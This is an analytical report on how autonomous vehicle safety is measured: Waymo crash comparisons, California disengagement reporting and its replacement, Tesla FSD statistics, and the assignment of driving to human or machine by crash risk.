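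Jang avoided the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The study compared all companies' driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 576 in total, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, typically a left turn through oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes, at 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of the human ones. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56. Each range covers several ways of deciding which crashes were serious enough to count.

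The finding about single-vehicle crashes is stronger than the one about left turns. Jang checked the language model's coding of single-vehicle crashes against the companies' forms and found that it had counted too many, so the true share is lower. Jang couldn't check the coding of left turns because the forms don't record which way the vehicles were heading. Jang also repeated the rear-end analysis without Waymo. Other companies' cars rear-ended someone about once for every seven times they were rear-ended, though the interval is wide.

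A crash type's share of all crashes does not measure its risk. Waymo has 48 percent fewer rear-end injury collisions per mile than the human benchmark. Yet these collisions make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17 percent of the benchmark's, because Waymo's other types of crash fell much further. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that the cars are bad at avoiding rear-end collisions. A fleet that crashed ten times as often per mile as people, but with the same mix of crash types, would look ordinary in a comparison of shares.

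### How much Waymo's own role matters

Waymo supplies the mileage data, writes the crash reports and employs the researchers who built the benchmarks. Outsiders can check some of this because Waymo publishes the federal report number of each crash it counts and the miles it drove in each small area. Several of the papers behind the method also passed peer review. In a comment that Waymo published, Carol Flannagan called the results consistent across locations. She is an expert but not a complete outsider to the industry, since Cruise supported her ride-hailing benchmark.

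Waymo's reported mileage is harder to check, and IIHS relied on it too. But the difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had driven about 48 million miles and reported 271 million. If the true distance were a fifth lower than reported, the reduction would be 78 percent instead of 82.

Hidden crashes are a more realistic worry, given what Cruise did. But for Waymo's true rate to match the human benchmark, it would have to have concealed more than 800 crashes in which someone was hurt, and the injured people, their lawyers and the police would all have had to keep quiet. Concealment could matter much more for serious injuries, because Waymo's count of those is about three.

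**Remote assistance.** Critics ask whether the cars are really autonomous if they can call on a human agent for help. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its program in line with industry practice. Whether the cars count as autonomous makes little difference to a comparison of crashes, because people on the street are just as safe whoever gave the advice. But the crash rate is for the whole service, agents included. A city could not use that rate to predict crashes if a company ran the same software with far fewer agents, or if the connection to them failed.

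**Empty cars.** Waymo's many trips without passengers lower its injury rate. Waymo now drives nearly half its California miles without a passenger (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In the crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars involved were empty. Of those 31 crashes, 81 percent damaged only property, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard.

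Waymo answers that its rate of airbag crashes, which don't depend on who is inside, is also 82 percent below the human benchmark. Jang found injuries in 28 percent of all driverless crashes and 44 percent of those with passengers. By a rough calculation from these shares, if every Waymo crash had been as likely to cause an injury as one with passengers, Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, still 72 percent below the benchmark.

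Empty miles also put more traffic on the road. A person who drives to the shops and parks adds few extra miles, but a robotaxi must first drive to the passenger. If nearly half of Waymo's miles are empty, it has about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger on board, which is about 65 percent below the rate for human drivers. The correction would be much smaller in a comparison with human ride-hailing drivers, who also cruise between fares.

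Waymo argues on its page that overall driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before its service caused more crashes than it prevented. This understates its case, because with an injury crash rate 82 percent lower, its cars would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. The calculation works only for trips that people would otherwise have driven, because a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey adds crash risk without replacing any human driving.

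## What disengagements and supervised miles can tell

Crash rates mean little until a fleet has driven millions of miles, and for years no driverless fleet had driven that far. Nearly every self-driving car on public roads carried a test driver, who watched the road and took over when something went wrong. Each takeover is called a *disengagement*, as is each time the system returns control to the driver.

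Developers and regulators turned to disengagements because they happen often. The lowest 2019 California rate in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is 76 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have 96 disengagements, enough to estimate the rate to within 20 percent, after about 1.3 million miles. At the human rate of serious-injury crashes, it would need about 460 million miles to have 96 such crashes. Disengagements can also help engineers correct faults before anyone is hurt, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* treats many of them as near misses.

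The figures soon became a way to rank companies. After California released its reports in January 2018, Insurance Journal (2018) wrote that Waymo was ahead of its rivals on "a key measure of autonomous driving performance".

### California's reports

The best-known data come from California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company with a testing permit to report disengagements once a year. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies did not have to report other takeovers, such as when a driver took over to park for lunch.

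For each disengagement, the company gave the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the machine or a person had initiated it. It also gave each car's autonomous miles per month, but it didn't have to split them by type of road. Researchers could therefore count the disengagements on city streets but could not calculate the rate per mile driven there.

The reports covered only testing. Companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). Waymo, which also has a permit for commercial service, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

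### From disengagements to crashes

Suppose a car has one disengagement every 10,000 miles, or 100 per million miles. Its crash rate without a supervisor depends on what fraction of those takeovers prevented a crash. If 1 in 100 did, the car alone would crash once per million miles, well below the 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles for American drivers. If 1 in 10 did, it would crash ten times per million miles, about three times the human rate. It would match human drivers only if the fraction were about 1 in 30.

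The full calculation also includes the crashes that happen despite the test driver:

Crash rate of the machine alone ≈ d × f + s

Here *d* is the number of disengagements per million miles, *f* is the fraction of disengagements that would otherwise have ended in a crash, and *s* is the number of crashes per million miles that the test driver did not prevent.

The fraction *f* depends on the test drivers as well as the software. Suppose two companies run identical software on identical streets. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt. They take over 500 times per million miles, and 0.4 percent of those takeovers prevent a crash. The other tells its drivers to wait. They take over 50 times per million miles, and 4 percent of those takeovers prevent a crash. Without their drivers, both companies' cars would have two more crashes per million miles, but the second company's disengagement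 rate is one-tenth of the first's.

The missing fraction, *f*, can't be calculated from crashes in the public record. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an early finding of one accident for every 178 disengagements, but those accidents happened, so they belong to *s*. The fraction *f* concerns crashes that test drivers prevented, which nobody can observe.

### Simulating the drive without the takeover

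Developers estimate the fraction by simulating the seconds after each takeover as if the machine had kept driving. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel.

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. Waymo's software receives the recorded sensor data and drives the simulated car for a few seconds. Engineers then check whether the simulated car overlaps at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.

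An overlap in the simulation doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. Suppose the car begins to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. In the simulation the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind repeats its recorded movements without braking and hits it. A real driver would probably have braked. Waymo therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movements with those from a model of human reactions, which includes a response time and limits on braking and steering. If the two still touch, engineers estimate the severity from the type of object, the speed and the angle.

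Schwall and colleagues used the software version that was running at the time of each takeover. Engineers had already used these events to improve newer versions, so using one of those would have made the car look better than it was.

| | Happened on the road | Simulated without the takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 18 | 29 | 47 |
| Airbag deployment, actual or expected | 3 | 5 | 8 |

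The road record alone gives about 0.5 airbag crashes per million miles. Adding the simulated crashes raises that to 1.3, so the record with an operator on board made the software look more than twice as safe as it was. The higher rate is based on only eight events, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.6 per million miles. That range is too wide to show whether Waymo's 2019 software was safer than human drivers.

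Schwall and colleagues at Waymo found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of disengagements. If the 29 that did lead to simulated contact were less than 0.1 percent of the total, there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo counted every time the autonomous mode ended, for any reason, while California counted only failures and safety-related takeovers. The fraction that would have ended in a crash therefore applies only to disengagements defined the same way. Applying one in a thousand to California's 76 disengagements per million miles gives 0.08 contacts per million miles, about one-sixtieth of the 4.8 that Waymo simulated.

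The large number of disengagements also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. If the simulation wrongly showed no contact for one takeover in a thousand, it would miss at least 29 contacts, as many as it found. Waymo's model of human reactions is proprietary and gives a single response to each situation, although real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations informative but not definitive.

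### What researchers found in the reports

Without such simulations, outside researchers could study only the disengagements. Early analyses by Banerjee and colleagues (2018) and Favarò and colleagues (2018) found that total disengagements rose with total miles, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). Any fleet with a steady disengagement rate would show this. Banerjee and colleagues also found that disengagements per mile fell over three years as companies gained experience, though the rates still missed the companies' own targets.

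Researchers also sorted disengagements by who initiated them and why. People initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements in a sample from 2014 to 2016, and 25 percent of the disengagements in a later sample studied by Boggs and colleagues (2020). Boggs and colleagues attributed 89 percent of disengagements to the system, including 35 percent to planning and 21 percent to perception. This breakdown helps engineers decide what to fix, but it does not measure danger, because a planning error may be anything from an awkward lane change to a turn into oncoming traffic.

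Later, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Min and colleagues, 2021) applied methods that engineers use for machines that repeatedly break down and get repaired. It used the dates of each test car's disengagements and its monthly miles to fit curves showing how the rate of disengagements per mile changed over time. The rate fell for some manufacturers. The data covered Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox from December 2017 to November 2019.

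*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) reanalyzes the same data with a simpler model, which adds up each company's disengagements and miles by month.

| Company | Disengagements | Per million miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 83 | −2%, may be chance |
| Cruise | 154 | 120 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 225 | −14% |
| Zoox | 58 | 593 | +1%, may be chance |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Its apparent improvement depends on the statistical assumptions. Its monthly disengagement counts had about twice the variance that the Poisson distribution predicts, perhaps because routes changed or disengagements came in clusters. Allowing for this widens the margin of error by about 40 percent, and Waymo's monthly change in disengagement rate could then be between a 5 percent fall and a 1 percent rise.

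These models can show whether a company's disengagement rate is falling. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also uses the rate as a proxy for the car's reliability when planning how long to test it. That works only if the fraction of disengagements that would have ended in a crash stays about the same. But as engineers fix the common, harmless faults, the remaining disengagements may well be more dangerous on average, in which case the rate would fall faster than the risk.

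### Why the counts are hard to compare

Companies had to decide which takeovers safety had "required", and they did not all decide the same way. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" for this reason. Even the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) described the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, although the rule's text covered only failures and safety-related takeovers.

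Routes affect disengagement rates just as they affect crash rates, so a company that moves to harder streets will look worse even if its software has improved. The delivery and robotaxi developer Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Its rate tripled, from about 490 to 1,550 per million miles. Consumer Watchdog took this as a bad sign for the robotaxi service Nuro is preparing with Uber and Lucid. That may be right, but harder routes, a new vehicle or more cautious test drivers could also raise the rate, and the totals don't show the cause.

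Ranking companies by disengagements also gives them a reason to intervene less. A test driver who waits another second to see whether the car will correct itself may improve the company's figures while putting other people at greater risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a car. The rate can therefore fall without anyone intending it and without any change to the software.

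The disengagement count also leaves out dangers that nobody noticed. If a car passes too close to a cyclist and neither the software nor the test driver reacts, there is no disengagement.

### What California collects now

California has dropped disengagement reporting. The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025, revised them twice and adopted them on April 28, 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules* (2026). The DMV said that the reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had argued for a narrower measure, saying that the old one would make safety problems hard to find among routine events.

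The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report each month every case in which a test driver took over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. Companies must report these cases even if their simulations predict that the car would have been fine. They must also report their test miles each month, and any driverless cars that get stuck in traffic. The new reports begin 120 days after the rules take effect.

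The requirement to report hard braking may be more useful. On roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph, companies must report each time the system brakes harder than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 mph). Unlike a takeover, hard braking doesn't depend on a test driver's judgment, and engineers can measure it the same way once the car has no test driver. But hard braking is sometimes the right response, so this count has no fixed relation to crashes either.

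The new failure reports still leave companies some discretion. If a test driver stops a car from running a red light, the company must decide whether the software malfunctioned or the driver was only being careful.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla is missing from the disengagement record because it reported no autonomous test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row (Goytia, 2026, *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles*). Instead, it publishes crash figures for customers who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that works on city streets as well as highways.

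These figures show only *s* in the formula above, the crashes that happened despite the supervisor. They leave out the crashes that owners prevented by taking over, so they can't show how often FSD would crash unsupervised.

Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset deploys, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*. Tesla attributes the collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, while the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. If an owner takes over from FSD in a difficult situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla attributes the crash to manual driving. The airbag threshold also leaves out most collisions with pedestrians and cyclists.

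According to Electrek, Tesla reported in mid-2026 one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. That makes FSD look eight times as safe. The other rates in the table come from figures Tesla released earlier in the year, as reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

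| Driving | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|
| Average US driver | 1.52 |
| Person driving a Tesla without active safety features | 1.17 |
| Person driving a Tesla with active safety features | 0.45 |
| Person supervising FSD | 0.19 |

People driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, already have 70 percent fewer major collisions than the average driver. The safety engineer Philip Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's US average is for cars more than 12 years old. The fairest comparison in the table is between the last two rows, where FSD's rate is 58 percent lower.

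Part of that gap comes from the choice of roads. Owners drove 63 percent of their FSD miles on highways in 2025, compared with 46 percent of the miles they drove themselves in cars with active safety features, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's dossier supporting its application for approval in Europe. Suppose major collisions, like fatal crashes, are 2.3 times as common per mile on other roads as on highways. The difference in road mix alone would then lower FSD's rate by 13 percent. Correcting for it would reduce the advantage from 58 percent to about 52 percent.

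The same correction had a much larger effect on Autopilot, Tesla's older system, which people used mostly on freeways. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer, found that its reported crash rate was 43 percent below that of Teslas using only active safety features. After he adjusted for Autopilot's larger share of freeway driving, the difference fell to 10 percent.

Tesla now avoids most of this problem by comparing rates on each type of road. The rate of major collisions with FSD was 69 percent lower on arterial roads, 50 percent lower on urban collectors (the busier local streets) and 40 percent lower on small local streets than the rate for people driving Teslas with active safety features. But Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. If owners use FSD for a dry afternoon commute and drive themselves through heavy rain at night,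 the manual miles are harder. Nobody outside Tesla can estimate how large this effect is.

Between April 10 and July 26, 2026, Tesla recorded no collisions in 26.0 million miles of supervised highway driving with FSD in five European countries, according to EVwire (2026). People driving Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 266.8 million highway miles. At that rate, 26.0 million miles would bring about 8.6 collisions, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 5,000. The result is strong evidence that collisions were rarer with FSD on, but it does not show whether the software, the supervision or the owners' choice of conditions was responsible, and more miles would not show this either.

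Tesla's figures are also hard to compare over time. In an earlier release, Tesla reported one major collision per 2.9 million miles with FSD and one per 505,000 for the average driver. Both figures have since improved, but Tesla has also revised its method, so safer driving may explain little of the change. In 2026 Senator Markey's office released a letter questioning Tesla's claim of "85% less crashes", which rests on the revised method. Goodall told The Verge, "I put very little faith in these numbers", citing alleged past deceptions by Tesla.

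### What insurers' research found

Insurance researchers can avoid the problem of owners choosing when to switch a system on by comparing cars that have the system with similar cars that don't, and counting every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. This makes the system's effect harder to detect, because the system is off for many of the miles.

In 2024 IIHS and its sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, made such comparisons for Nissan and BMW models, using police reports and insurance claims. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented more crashes than features such as automatic emergency braking already did. Those systems were older and simpler than FSD, so the result doesn't refute Tesla's figures, but it shows that a system can take over much of the steering and braking without a measurable effect on crashes.

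One possible reason is that supervising a system makes drivers less attentive. IIHS warns that monotony reduces people's attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much. A better system may therefore need fewer takeovers but have a less attentive driver ready to make them. For a Level 2 car, the combined crash rate already includes the effect of that inattention.

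## Assigning driving to the controller with the lower risk

A city or a car maker that knows how often people and machines crash in each driving condition can use those rates to decide who should drive. It divides all driving into conditions, such as city streets at night. For each condition, let *m* be the number of miles, *h* the expected harm per mile with a person driving, and *a* the expected harm per mile with the machine driving. The machine drives wherever *a* is lower than *h*, and a person drives everywhere else. The total harm is then:

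m₁ × min(h₁, a₁) + m₂ × min(h₂, a₂) + …

Here min(h, a) is the smaller of h and a. Each term is as small as possible, so no other way of dividing up the same conditions gives a lower total.

The table applies the rule to an invented region with 100 million miles of driving a year, using crashes as the measure of harm. Rates are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Condition | Million miles | Human rate | Machine rate | Crashes, all human | Crashes, all machine | Crashes, by condition |
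|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway by day | 50 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 40 | 50 | 40 (person drives) |
| City by day | 30 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 90 | 30 | 30 (machine drives) |
| City by night | 15 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 90 | 22.5 | 22.5 (machine drives) |
| Snow | 5 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 25 | 45 | 25 (person drives) |
| Total | 100 | | | 245 | 147.5 | 117.5 |

Averaged over all miles, the machine's crash rate is 40 percent below the human rate, but in snow the machine crashes nearly twice as often as people. Assigning driving by condition avoids 30 more crashes than letting the machine drive everywhere because its average is lower. Of those 30, 20 are in snow, which accounts for only 5 percent of the miles. The total of 117.5 crashes leaves out any that happen because control changes hands during a trip.

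Crash counts can also be a poor measure of harm. Suppose 10 percent of human freeway crashes cause a serious injury but only 5 percent of the machine's do. Per million miles, people then have 0.72 minor and 0.08 serious crashes, and the machine has 0.95 and 0.05. If a serious crash counts as much as 20 minor ones, the harm is 2.32 for people and 1.95 for the machine, so the machine should drive on the freeway even though it crashes more often. If a serious crash counts as fewer than about eight minor ones, people should drive instead. Whoever applies the rule has to choose that weight, and the choice can matter as much as the crash data.

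### Conditions with too little data

The table lists every rate as if it were known, but a machine will usually have driven few miles in the conditions that worry people most. Suppose nobody knows the machine's rate in snow, and a trial of 1 million snow miles produced 3 crashes. The best estimate is 3 crashes per million miles, which is better than the human rate of 5. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and a machine with the human crash rate would have three or fewer crashes in such a trial 27 percent of the time, so the trial doesn't establish which driver is safer. If the machine's true rate is 3, giving it all 5 million snow miles would prevent 10 crashes a year. If the true rate is 8.8, the machine would have 19 more crashes a year than human drivers would.

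One rule is to choose the controller with the lower estimated crash rate, which here assigns driving in snow to the machine. With little data, this rule makes bad mistakes in both directions. A machine with a true rate of 9 has a 41 percent chance of driving 100,000 snow miles without a crash, and its estimated rate would then be zero. A much better machine, with a true rate of 1, has about a 10 percent chance of at least one crash over the same distance. Its estimated rate would then be 10 or more, and the rule would assign driving in snow to humans. That error could last for years, because a machine that no longer drives in snow collects no data to correct it.

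A cautious regulator could instead require the upper end of the confidence interval for the machine's crash rate to lie below the human rate. After 3 crashes in 1 million miles the upper end is 8.8, so people keep driving. A machine could pass a trial of that length only by having no crashes, since a single crash puts the upper end at 5.6. A machine that kept crashing 3 times per million miles would need about 5 million miles to pass, which is as much as the whole region drives in snow in a year. This rule protects the public from a machine that is worse than human drivers, but it does less visible harm if the machine is better, because people go on having 10 avoidable crashes each year. Also, if a machine may not drive in snow until it has passed a trial there, it can never start.

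Deliberate trial miles fill that gap. Suppose engineers think the machine's true rate in snow is either 3 or 9, with equal odds. The average is 6, so the machine shouldn't do all the snow driving yet, and a trial of 1 million miles would cause one extra crash on average. The region would then give the machine the rest of the snow driving only if the trial produced four or fewer crashes, which is the best cutoff here. A machine with a rate of 3 would pass 82 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 9 would pass about 5 percent of the time. On average, the region would have about 3.5 fewer crashes in every later year, compared with one extra crash during the trial.

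The people on the road during the trial bear that risk, and most of them never agreed to it. If the machine is the bad one, they suffer four extra crashes. A test driver in the car would reduce the danger, but the trial would then measure the machine and the driver together.

The safer controller is hardest to identify when the two crash rates are close, but choosing the wrong one then causes few extra crashes. On the region's freeways, 50 million machine miles with 50 crashes would give an interval from 0.74 to 1.32 crashes per million miles, which includes the human rate of 0.8. If the machine's true rate were the observed 1.0, letting it drive would cause only 10 more crashes than human drivers over those 50 million miles. Caution matters more in snow, where the machine's plausible crash rates range from far below the human rate to far above it.

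### Finer conditions, fewer crashes

Assigning driving by narrower conditions should work better, because a machine may be good on dry nights and bad on wet ones. But every split leaves fewer crashes in each category. The machine would have 22.5 crashes in a year of city driving at night. Splitting those miles by wet or dry roads, weekday or weekend, four districts and three blocks of hours would give 48 categories that average less than half a crash each, and about 63 percent of them would have none. Real fleets have the same problem. Waymo has had about 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles, so splitting them by hour of the week would leave an average of about one in each of the 168 categories.

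Sorting conditions by such small crash counts also makes the machine look safer than it is. Suppose there are 20 conditions, the machine and human drivers both have a true rate of 3 crashes per million miles in all of them, and the machine has driven 1 million miles in each. The best-estimate rule would give the machine the eight or nine conditions in which it happened to have two crashes or fewer. Its recorded rate in those conditions would average 1.4, less than half the human rate. That advantage would vanish in the next year's data. Analysts therefore have to test an assignment on miles that they didn't use to choose it.

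Analysts can estimate the effect of each condition, such as darkness or rain, separately and then multiply the effects. If the machine crashes once per million miles in the city by day, 1.5 times as often at night and 1.2 times as often in rain, its estimated rate on rainy nights is 1.8 crashes per million miles, even if it has hardly driven on any. This method uses all the data, but it assumes that darkness and rain don't make each other worse, as they might when headlights glare off a wet road.

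### Who would be driving

The human rate in each condition is an average of very different drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017) calculated crash rates by age, dividing drivers' police-reported crashes in 2014 and 2015 by the miles that people of the same age said they drove.

| Age of driver | All crashes per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Fatal crashes per 100 million miles |
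|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 14.3 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| 18–19 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 2.47 |
| 20–24 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 2.15 |
| 30–39 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.20 |
| 60–69 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.04 |
| 70–79 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 1.79 |
| 80 and over | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.85 |

Newer data show a similar gap for young drivers. In *Teenagers*, a review for IIHS, Weast uses mileage from 2022 and puts the crash rate of drivers aged 16 to 19 at more than four times that of older drivers.

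Nationally, drivers in their sixties had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the same rate as Waymo. The match means little, because the national figure covers easier roads and only police-reported crashes. A driver's risk is useful for deciding whether the person or the machine should drive only if both risk figures cover the same roads.

The oldest drivers have the highest rate of fatal crashes but not of crashes in general. Their deaths mostly reflect frailty, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026). They would be just as frail when riding as passengers, so letting a machine drive would prevent fewer of these deaths than the fatal crash rate suggests.

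Alcohol raises the risk far more than old age does. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* describes a study in Virginia Beach in which researchers tested more than 3,000 drivers at crash scenes over 20 months. A week after each crash, they returned at the same hour and tested drivers going the same way, 6,000 in all. This design separates the effect of alcohol from the effect of being on a dangerous road at a dangerous hour. According to NHTSA, drivers at a breath alcohol level of 0.08, the usual legal limit, had about 4 times the crash risk of sober drivers, and those at 0.15 had 12 times the risk. In 2020, drivers at or above 0.15 were involved in 67 percent of the 11,654 deaths in alcohol-impaired crashes (NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving*).

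Fatigue is harder to measure because police have no test for it. Drowsiness accounts for 16 percent of police-attended crashes in south-west England but 2.4 percent of crashes in the United States. *Convergent validity of video-based observer rating of drowsiness* suggests that this gap may come from different criteria. The same paper cites a pooled analysis of 70,098 drivers in which drowsiness doubled crash risk.

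These multipliers can change which controller should drive. Suppose the rates in the invented region describe a sober, rested adult, and that each factor multiplies the risk by the same amount in all conditions, which is only roughly true.

| Driver | Freeway by day (machine: 1.0) | Snow (machine: 9.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Sober, rested adult | 0.8, person drives | 5, person drives |
| Drowsy adult | 1.6, machine drives | 10, machine drives |
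| Teenager | 3.2, machine drives | 20, machine drives |
| Adult at 0.08 alcohol | 3.2, machine drives | 20, machine drives |
| Adult at 0.15 alcohol | 9.6, machine drives | 60, machine drives |

Even a machine that is poor in snow is a better choice than a drunk driver. (Staying at home is better than either.)

### Replacing the worst drivers first

If there aren't enough machines for every trip, they should go where the human crash rate exceeds the machine's by the most. At the rates above, a machine with 3 crashes per million miles would prevent about 11 crashes for each million miles it took over from drivers aged 16 and 17, and about 0.3 for each million it took over from drivers in their thirties.

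The economist John Quiggin proposed a policy based on this idea in a blog post, *Bad drivers should have their cars driven by robots* (2018). He argued that a small share of drivers cause most crashes, that traffic citations identify many of these drivers in advance, and that automated cars already drove better than they did. He concluded that people with bad records should not drive again. Courts and licensing authorities are reluctant to revoke a person's license because the person also loses mobility, and an automated car removes that reason for leniency.

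Quiggin's evidence was that General Motors' test cars had been in 22 crashes in California in one year, and the company said its cars caused none of them. Quiggin noted that this would be extremely unlikely if each side were equally likely to be at fault. But the cars carried backup drivers, and legal fault is a narrow measure of how well a car drives. A commenter who read the reports said that in one crash, a test car began to change lanes, moved back and hit a motorcyclist, and the police blamed the motorcyclist.

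The figures for bad drivers were also wrong. Quiggin started from a rule of thumb that 20 percent of drivers cause 80 percent of crashes, applied it a second time to the remaining drivers, and concluded that 4 percent cause 96 percent. The correct result is that 36 percent of drivers cause 96 percent of crashes. Another commenter instead applied the rule a second time to the worst fifth of drivers and got 4 percent causing 64 percent.

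Neither version separates bad drivers from unlucky ones. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles can expect about 0.12 crashes in three years. If every driver were equally safe, about 11 percent would still crash in that time by chance. A policy based on past crashes would therefore take many ordinary drivers off the road. Citations are more common than crashes, so they give more information about a driver, and Quiggin cites research that finds them the best predictor of future crashes. But they also depend on where the police patrol.

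Commenters also objected that new drivers are bad partly because they are learning, and they can't learn if a machine always drives. Graduated licensing, which all American states now use in some form, offers a partial answer. It keeps new drivers out of the riskiest situations, such as driving at night or with teenage passengers, so it already assigns driving by condition. Weast reports that these systems substantially reduce crashes among new drivers, and that recent studies find no rise in crashes when the same drivers are older. But graduated licensing still requires many hours of supervised practice, which new drivers wouldn't get if a machine did all the driving.

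Another commenter thought that most bad drivers lack caution rather than skill. Quiggin agreed that the worst drivers tend to be the most confident, so a voluntary scheme would attract the wrong people. Others asked who would pay for the cars, whether they could go everywhere bad drivers need to go, and why the state shouldn't simply revoke bad drivers' licenses and have them take the bus.

The last of these was the most damaging at the time. In *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (2021), Quiggin conceded reading too much into early successes in the desert, when engineers had solved only the easiest part of the problem. Driverless taxis have since built up a strong record in several cities, so the argument now has force there. It still has little force for a bad driver in rural Vermont, because no driverless service operates there.

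### The miles people choose to drive

The human crash rate in any condition is measured only on the people who chose to drive in it. Suppose the invented region has confident drivers, who crash 4 times per million miles in snow, and nervous drivers, who crash 12 times. In ordinary weather each group drives half the miles. When it snows, most nervous drivers stay home, so their group drives only an eighth of the miles. The recorded human rate is then 0.875 × 4 + 0.125 × 12 = 5, the figure in the table. If each group still drove half the miles in snow, the rate would be 8.

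A machine with a snow rate of 7 is worse than people by the recorded figure and better by the other. Whether it would reduce crashes depends on who rides in it. It would add 3 crashes per million miles it took over from confident drivers and prevent 5 per million it took over from nervous ones. If it carried nervous people who would otherwise have stayed at home, all of its crashes would be extra, but those people would also gain trips they wanted to make.

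A per-mile crash rate also leaves out the crashes people avoid by sensibly deciding not to drive. A commenter on Quiggin's post who lives up a steep, unpaved road in Vermont pointed out that an experienced driver may suspect ice on the hill ahead and think twice about trying it. Similarly, Waymo's cars stop operating in heavy fog. The assignment rule therefore needs a third option, in which neither the person nor the machine drives, for when both rates are high and the trip can wait.

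Applying the rule changes the record it relies on. Suppose drunk drivers account for a tenth of city miles at night and crash 12 times as often as sober ones. The human rate of 6 crashes per million miles is then a weighted average of about 2.9 for sober drivers and 34 for drunk ones. If the machine takes over from the drunk drivers first, taking over the remaining miles prevents about 1.4 crashes per million miles, compared with the 4.5 implied by the table. If the machine ends up driving all city miles at night, there will be no current human rate to compare it with.

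Random assignment would remove most of this bias. A car maker could offer the automated system free to a randomly chosen half of its customers, then compare all crashes in the two groups, whoever was driving. The customers' choices would affect both groups equally.

### Price as a means of assignment

Insurance can shift driving to the safer controller without a ban. If an insurer charges less per mile when the machine drives, owners have a reason to let it drive, and an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money.

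The American insurer Lemonade began selling such a policy to Tesla owners in January 2026. It charges half as much per mile when FSD is on, using data from Tesla's software to identify those miles. The policy started in Arizona and had spread to Oregon, Indiana and Colorado by the summer (eMarketer's *Lemonade’s Tesla discount tests a new model for auto insurance*). In October, Lemonade extended it to older Teslas (Lemonade, 2026). The discount was still about 50 percent late that month, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026).

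The discount doesn't follow the risk closely. Lemonade's explanation of the policy cites Tesla figures of 52 percent fewer crashes with FSD overall, but only 14 percent fewer on highways and 63 percent fewer elsewhere. If a manual mile costs 10 cents to insure, a discount that matched those figures would be 1.4 cents on highways and 6.3 cents on other roads, but Lemonade takes off 5 cents on both.

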